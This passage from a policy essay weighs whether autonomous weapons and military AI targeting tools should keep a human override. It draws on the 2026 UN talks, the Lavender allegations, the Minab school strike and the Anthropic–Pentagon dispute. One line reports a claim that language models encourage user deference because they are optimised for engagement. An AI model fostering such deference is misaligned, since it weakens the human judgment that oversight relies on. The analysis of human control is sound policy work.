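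Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the last night. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all three terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

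JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes Russia's part in the final hours in much more detail than America's, so it is hard to tell whether the United States alone would have blocked the stronger text. Both countries can veto whatever comes next, including any rule on intervention or deactivation. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention.

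## The arguments for and against keeping an override

Hardly anyone wants a person to approve every radar sweep, and few people want a ship's defenses to wait for human approval during an attack, so the dispute is about the many decisions in between. Supporters of keeping an override mostly worry about mistakes that nobody foresaw, while opponents of requiring one worry about depending on someone who may be slow, tired or out of contact.

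### Why keep someone who can intervene

An AI trained on examples may fail when it meets something those examples didn't include. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that this matters more as militaries consider moving autonomous targeting out of air defence and into cities and ground combat. Over open sea, almost anything that skims the waves towards a warship at 1,100 kilometres per hour is a missile, but in a city, a man with a tube on his shoulder may be carrying a rocket launcher or a length of drainpipe. A person who has never seen such a scene can still notice a plumber's van parked next to the man and infer that the tube is probably a pipe.

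People also fail in unfamiliar conditions. The Patriot crews of 2003 had trained for a heavy missile attack but instead faced large numbers of friendly aircraft. A person can also catch what the software misses only if the sensors show it. Still, a person and a program tend to fail in different situations, so together they are a much better safeguard than two checks that fail in the same ones.

The law of war gives another reason to keep an override. It requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians (distinction) and to refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage (proportionality). Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but no sensor can measure whether four deaths are excessive for destroying one launcher, and that judgment may change if the launcher is about to fire at a town. Viveros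 Alvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, adds that people can't properly understand how opaque systems reach their outputs, which makes it harder to leave such judgments to those systems.

However, people can make many of these judgments in advance. A commander who sends a munition to attack radars in an empty desert has already weighed the likely harm. The legal case for an override during the attack therefore depends on how much can change between the commander's judgment and impact. Far more can change while a drone searches a province for nine hours than during a missile's ten-second flight.

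Another argument for keeping an override is that many people think a human being should answer for a wrongful death, and nobody can court-martial a program. The signers of a letter to Congress, including a former general counsel to the US Army, want humans to keep the final decision over lethal force. Vice President Vance has also said that humans must make life-and-death decisions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

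Holding someone responsible doesn't strictly require an override. Much of the existing law already applies to whoever is responsible for the decision, ABC 17 News reports, and a commander who activates a weapon can be responsible for it without being able to call it back. But responsibility can become harder to assign. If a drone swarm breaks the law while hunting down tanks from a formation that has scattered, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible, according to Just Security. An operator who was watching and could have stopped the swarm is a much more obvious person to hold responsible.

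That operator may also be a convenient person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology and the institution behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, for example, an Army board wanted the tactical director reprimanded, although the Army had cut its crews' training before the war.

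Blaming the operator is fair only if the operator had the time, information and authority to refuse. Otherwise the people who designed the job are responsible. The argument from responsibility therefore supports an override that operators can use in practice. An override they can't use makes it harder to hold the designers responsible, because investigators can blame the operator and look no further.

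The last argument is that autonomous systems can start a conflict by accident, as Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* warns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rival navies each keep 20 armed drones over the same strait, and that each drone fires by mistake once in 10,000 hours. In a 30-day month the 40 drones fly 28,800 hours, so they will fire about three mistaken shots. If the other side's drones return fire automatically, better target recognition wouldn't prevent it, because they would be correctly identifying a drone that had shot at them. Preventing it requires someone to consider whether the first shot was an accident.

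People escalate by mistake too, as the crew of the Vincennes did when they shot down an airliner during a fight with gunboats. But when only a drone is under threat, holding fire risks at most the loss of the drone, so requiring human approval to fire would add little risk in such a stand-off. It would be far riskier for a warship with hundreds of people on board.

### Why not require one everywhere

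Suppose 50 attack drones reach a base within one minute and an operator needs four seconds to approve each shot. The operator can approve only 15 shots, so the other 35 drones will get through. This is a strong argument against requiring prior approval, but a much weaker one against an override. With an override, the guns can engage all 50 drones without waiting for the operator, who watches for the one aircraft that shouldn't be a target but may act too late to save it.

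An override can still do harm at that speed, because the operator may wrongly stop the guns and commanders may rely on a safeguard that can't work in four seconds. In fast defence, the most important decision is therefore when to switch the automatic mode on and off.

Jamming is a harder problem, since a drone that needs its operator becomes useless when the enemy blocks the link. Just Security describes the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without any operator contact. An army that insisted on a live link could lose its drones to jammers while V2Us kept flying. (A Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, may have attacked without a link in Libya several years earlier, but its manufacturer disputes this.)

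The same article shows that a person can still choose the target even if jamming later cuts the link. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the target groups on their screens, and software could keep a drone on course after it lost contact. The operators risked losing the power to abort, but they had already selected what to attack. This works for parked bombers, but not for launchers that move around behind a heavily jammed front, where nobody can select a target before the link goes. Supporters of a rule that a person must choose the target should admit that it means giving up some attacks on such launchers.

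People also make mistakes that machines don't. Stanley (2026), testifying to Congress as the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled that intelligence analysts used to spend sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to this work, started partly because of the effects of that fatigue on analysts. An analyst that tired may not do better than software. In experiments, people have also abandoned right answers because a robot that was guessing told them to.

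But Stanley's example supports having software search the video and alert the analyst, not taking away the analyst's say over what the software finds. Designers can also limit the harm from human error by letting a tired operator cancel attacks but not add new ones. The operator's mistakes can then lead only to missed targets, which is a risk worth taking in a planned strike but not always in missile defence.

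Finally, an enemy who has learned to imitate the operator might use the override to send a false "stop". If this reached a city's air defences just before a raid, it could help the attacker more than jamming would. Engineers can reduce the risk by authenticating every command, using a wired control where the crew sits near the weapon, and making the channel unable to start an attack. A weapon without an override is also vulnerable to interference, because it usually still needs target data and software updates. An enemy who can change the target list can do much more harm than one who can only call off an attack.

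### When approval is only nominal

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the 2026 war with Iran, confirmed that they used advanced AI tools to sort through data. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes his assurance that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Critics object that even if a person makes the final decision, they can still add nothing to it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says in the institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that people are prone to accept an algorithm's recommendations without corroborating them.

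The pace of the war makes it reasonable to worry that people had too little time to review targets, but the published figures can't confirm this. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* reports about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Staff work in parallel and had prepared many of the targets long before, so that interval doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target. With 100 reviewers working around the clock, for example, each target could have had 2 hours and 24 minutes of one reviewer's time.

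Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, and suggests that Cooper confirmed it. He said only that some processes had gone from taking hours or days to taking seconds, which could refer to searching a database. At that hourly rate, a headquarters would need about 167 reviewers working at once to give each decision ten minutes of attention. None of these accounts gives the number of reviewers or the time they spent on each target.

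Testing the software won't settle whether to keep an override. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current model evaluations provide little information about hierarchical organisations under time pressure or operators who gradually lose their skills. It also suggests that many language models encourage deference because developers optimise them to keep users engaged.

The best-known allegation of nominal approval concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza after the attack of 7 October 2023. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025) reviews Lavender as a reported case of decision support, in which software advises the people who order strikes. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians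 as suspected militants. They said officers sometimes spent about twenty seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, even though a sample check had found the system wrong in about 10% of cases.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal criteria.

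In both accounts, analysts used software that combined intelligence about people. The accounts differ on whether the software produced suspects and how carefully anyone checked them. The officers are anonymous, but there were six of them and they described their own work. The military's statement about verification describes what its rules require, which is weak evidence of what officers did when they were busy.

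If the officers are right, the check could hardly have worked, because confirming that a suspect is male exposes a mistake only when the software has marked a woman. If the 10% rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and this check would have passed every man among them. That figure is not a count of wrongful deaths, since marking someone was not the same as attacking them. On paper, these officers' power to approve in advance gave them more control than an override would.

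### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times.

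Many people suspected that AI was involved. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform for the US military, to identify the school as a target. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that in Iran, Maven combined data from radars, satellites, drones and intercepted communications, matched targets with the units best placed to strike them, and proposed how to carry out the attacks.

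Later reporting mostly attributes the strike to human error rather than AI. A Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) blamed a probable intelligence error on the target list. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said that the compound had probably been on a list Central Command had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Those reviewers could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school.

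| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | Remains of a Tomahawk missile and officials' accounts of a preliminary inquiry, though the US has not formally accepted responsibility |
| The target data were out of date | People briefed on the inquiry, supported by satellite images |
| US forces used AI in the wider campaign | Public statements by Cooper and Stanley |
| AI selected or mislabelled the school | No public evidence, and Albergotti's sources blame people |
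| More automated checks would have saved the school | Plausible, but nobody has published a test |

Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. The school had a website and appeared in a business listing, so even a simple search might have found it. But software that relies on the same old record will repeat the error. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking only whether an AI misidentified the school is too narrow, since AI is one part of a larger system of people, databases and procedures.

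Adding reviewers does little to catch errors in a record they all rely on. Suppose three people check each target and each independently catches 80% of errors. Only 0.8% of errors get past all three. But if one error in ten lies in a database entry that all three rely on, and none of them can see it, 10.7% get through. A fourth reviewer using the same database would reduce that only to 10.1%. A fresh satellite image or a web search would help far more. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps that would flag anomalies for a person to examine. AI would then help find possible errors, while people kept the power to cancel the strike.

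The public may never learn exactly what AI did at Minab. Central Command received an outside investigation in April, according to KEYT, but an official said the failures went back years and through several layers, so the command kept examining them. AP (2026) found in July that there was still no final accounting, and in October Airwars still recorded no US admission. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) describes an earlier case in which a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether a specific strike had used AI. Amnesty International (2026) nonetheless concluded that the US broke the law by failing to take all feasible precautions, a duty that applies whether or not software was involved.

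The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body in the US Congress, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September, which it had announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The witnesses came from Amnesty, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that they warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The witness list included nobody from the Pentagon or its suppliers who could have explained how long reviews take.

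The Minab case is stronger evidence for the witnesses' conclusion than for their worry about speed. The people who checked that target apparently had years to correct the record and at least a day for the final review. They had the authority to remove it from the list, but the information in front of them gave them no reason to.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over who may decide whether a weapon needs any human involvement. They were negotiating to put Anthropic's Claude models on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons.

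Anthropic cited safety and ethics, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. His objection is to current technology and does not rule out such weapons later.

The Pentagon called the restrictions unnecessary because military policy and legislation already covered the matter, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. It also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Todd Blanche, who headed the Justice Department, said that control of military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, not a technology company, according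 to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

Blanche's point about democracy is serious, because voters can remove a president but not a supplier's chief executive. A commander also can't plan an operation around software whose maker might object halfway through. But a company that declines to sell for one purpose isn't giving anyone orders. The claim that existing rules already covered autonomous weapons is only partly right, since the Pentagon's directive requires a senior review for many of them but prohibits none.

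In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to compel Anthropic's cooperation under the Defense Production Act, as a company essential to national security, or to label it a supply-chain risk. The two threats are hard to reconcile. He chose the label in March, and Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California blocked one of the government's orders on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. Two of the three appeals judges seemed sceptical of Anthropic at a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that they suggested the unpredictability of AI tools could help justify the label. Anthropic had kept Claude out of autonomous weapons largely because of that unpredictability.

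In August the California court ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government would probably appeal, and the Washington case continued. By 3 September the Pentagon still classified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to the OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026).

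None of these rulings decides whether weapons should have an override. A contractual limit is a poor substitute for one because it applies to a single supplier's product and gives an operator no way to stop an attack. Such a limit wouldn't have affected a strike like the one on Minab, where Claude's reported role in Maven was to scan and summarise documents for the people who made the decisions.

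### How the arguments change from sensor to weapon

The same argument can be decisive for a weapon and nearly irrelevant to a radar.

| Argument | Sensor control | Target recommendation | Weapon release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For an override** | | | |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Moderate, since people can usually look again | Strong, since a wrong label misleads everyone who relies on it | Very strong, since nobody can undo a strike |
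| Legal judgment | Weak and indirect | Strong | Strong if the scene can change after approval |
| Responsibility for deaths | Weak, unless a crew depends on the sensor | Strong, with a high risk of misplaced blame | Strong |
| Accidental escalation | Usually weak | Moderate | Very strong in a stand-off |
| **Against requiring one** | | | |
| Attacks too fast for people | Usually weak | Weak for planned strikes | Strong in missile defence |
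| Jammed links | Weak with a crew on board | Weak at a headquarters | Strong for uncrewed weapons |
| Human error | Often strong | Moderate, since a cancelled target can return to the list | Depends on the cost of a missed shot |
| False commands | Weak for a cockpit switch | Weak | Strong for defences that take orders by radio |

The arguments on both sides are strongest for weapon release, so the circumstances matter more than any general rule. For a strike on a building, almost nothing in the lower half of the table applies, and a person should both approve the attack and be able to cancel it. When a munition searches for hours, the scene can change and the link can fail, so a person should choose the target while there is still contact. A ship's gun defending against a missile attack has to fire without waiting for a person. In peacetime, next to a rival's patrol boats, the same gun is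 a good candidate for requiring a person's approval before it fires, because a mistaken shot could start a war.

The usual objections to human control mostly don't apply to target recommendation. No weapon is in the air, there is no radio link for an enemy to jam or spoof, and staff can take longer if a commander lets them. The danger is that a reviewer has full formal authority but no independent information to base a decision on. Officers who check only a suspect's sex and reviewers who see only an old database entry need more time and a source that the recommendation didn't already use, rather than a better override button.

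The case for an override is modest for most sensors, because it is usually easy to correct a sensor that is pointed at the wrong place, and frequent interference wastes time. One exception is fire-control radar, which guides weapons. A foreign pilot may interpret a radar lock as preparation to shoot, so pointing the radar at an aircraft can escalate a crisis even if nobody intends to fire.

The other exception is a sensor that protects the people who carry it. On the U-2, ARTUµ chose between looking for launchers and looking for aircraft that might attack the pilot. This choice has little to do with the law on protecting civilians, but it could still lead to a death. The danger alone doesn't mean the pilot should have had the final say, because commanders may order crews to take risks for a mission. But a commander can weigh that risk on the day and answer for it afterwards, whereas ARTUµ's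 scoring had fixed the acceptable risk before take-off.

The objections to an override are also unusually weak in this case. The pilot sits next to the controls, so an enemy can't jam or fake the command, and the pilot has time to act when a fighter is minutes away. Human error is still a problem, since a frightened pilot may search the sky far too often, but designers could limit the number of extra searches. If a search takes two seconds, as in the invented example used for the U-2, and the pilot may demand five extra searches in any ten minutes, the pilot can take at most ten seconds in 600 from the hunt for launchers, or 1.7% of the radar's time.
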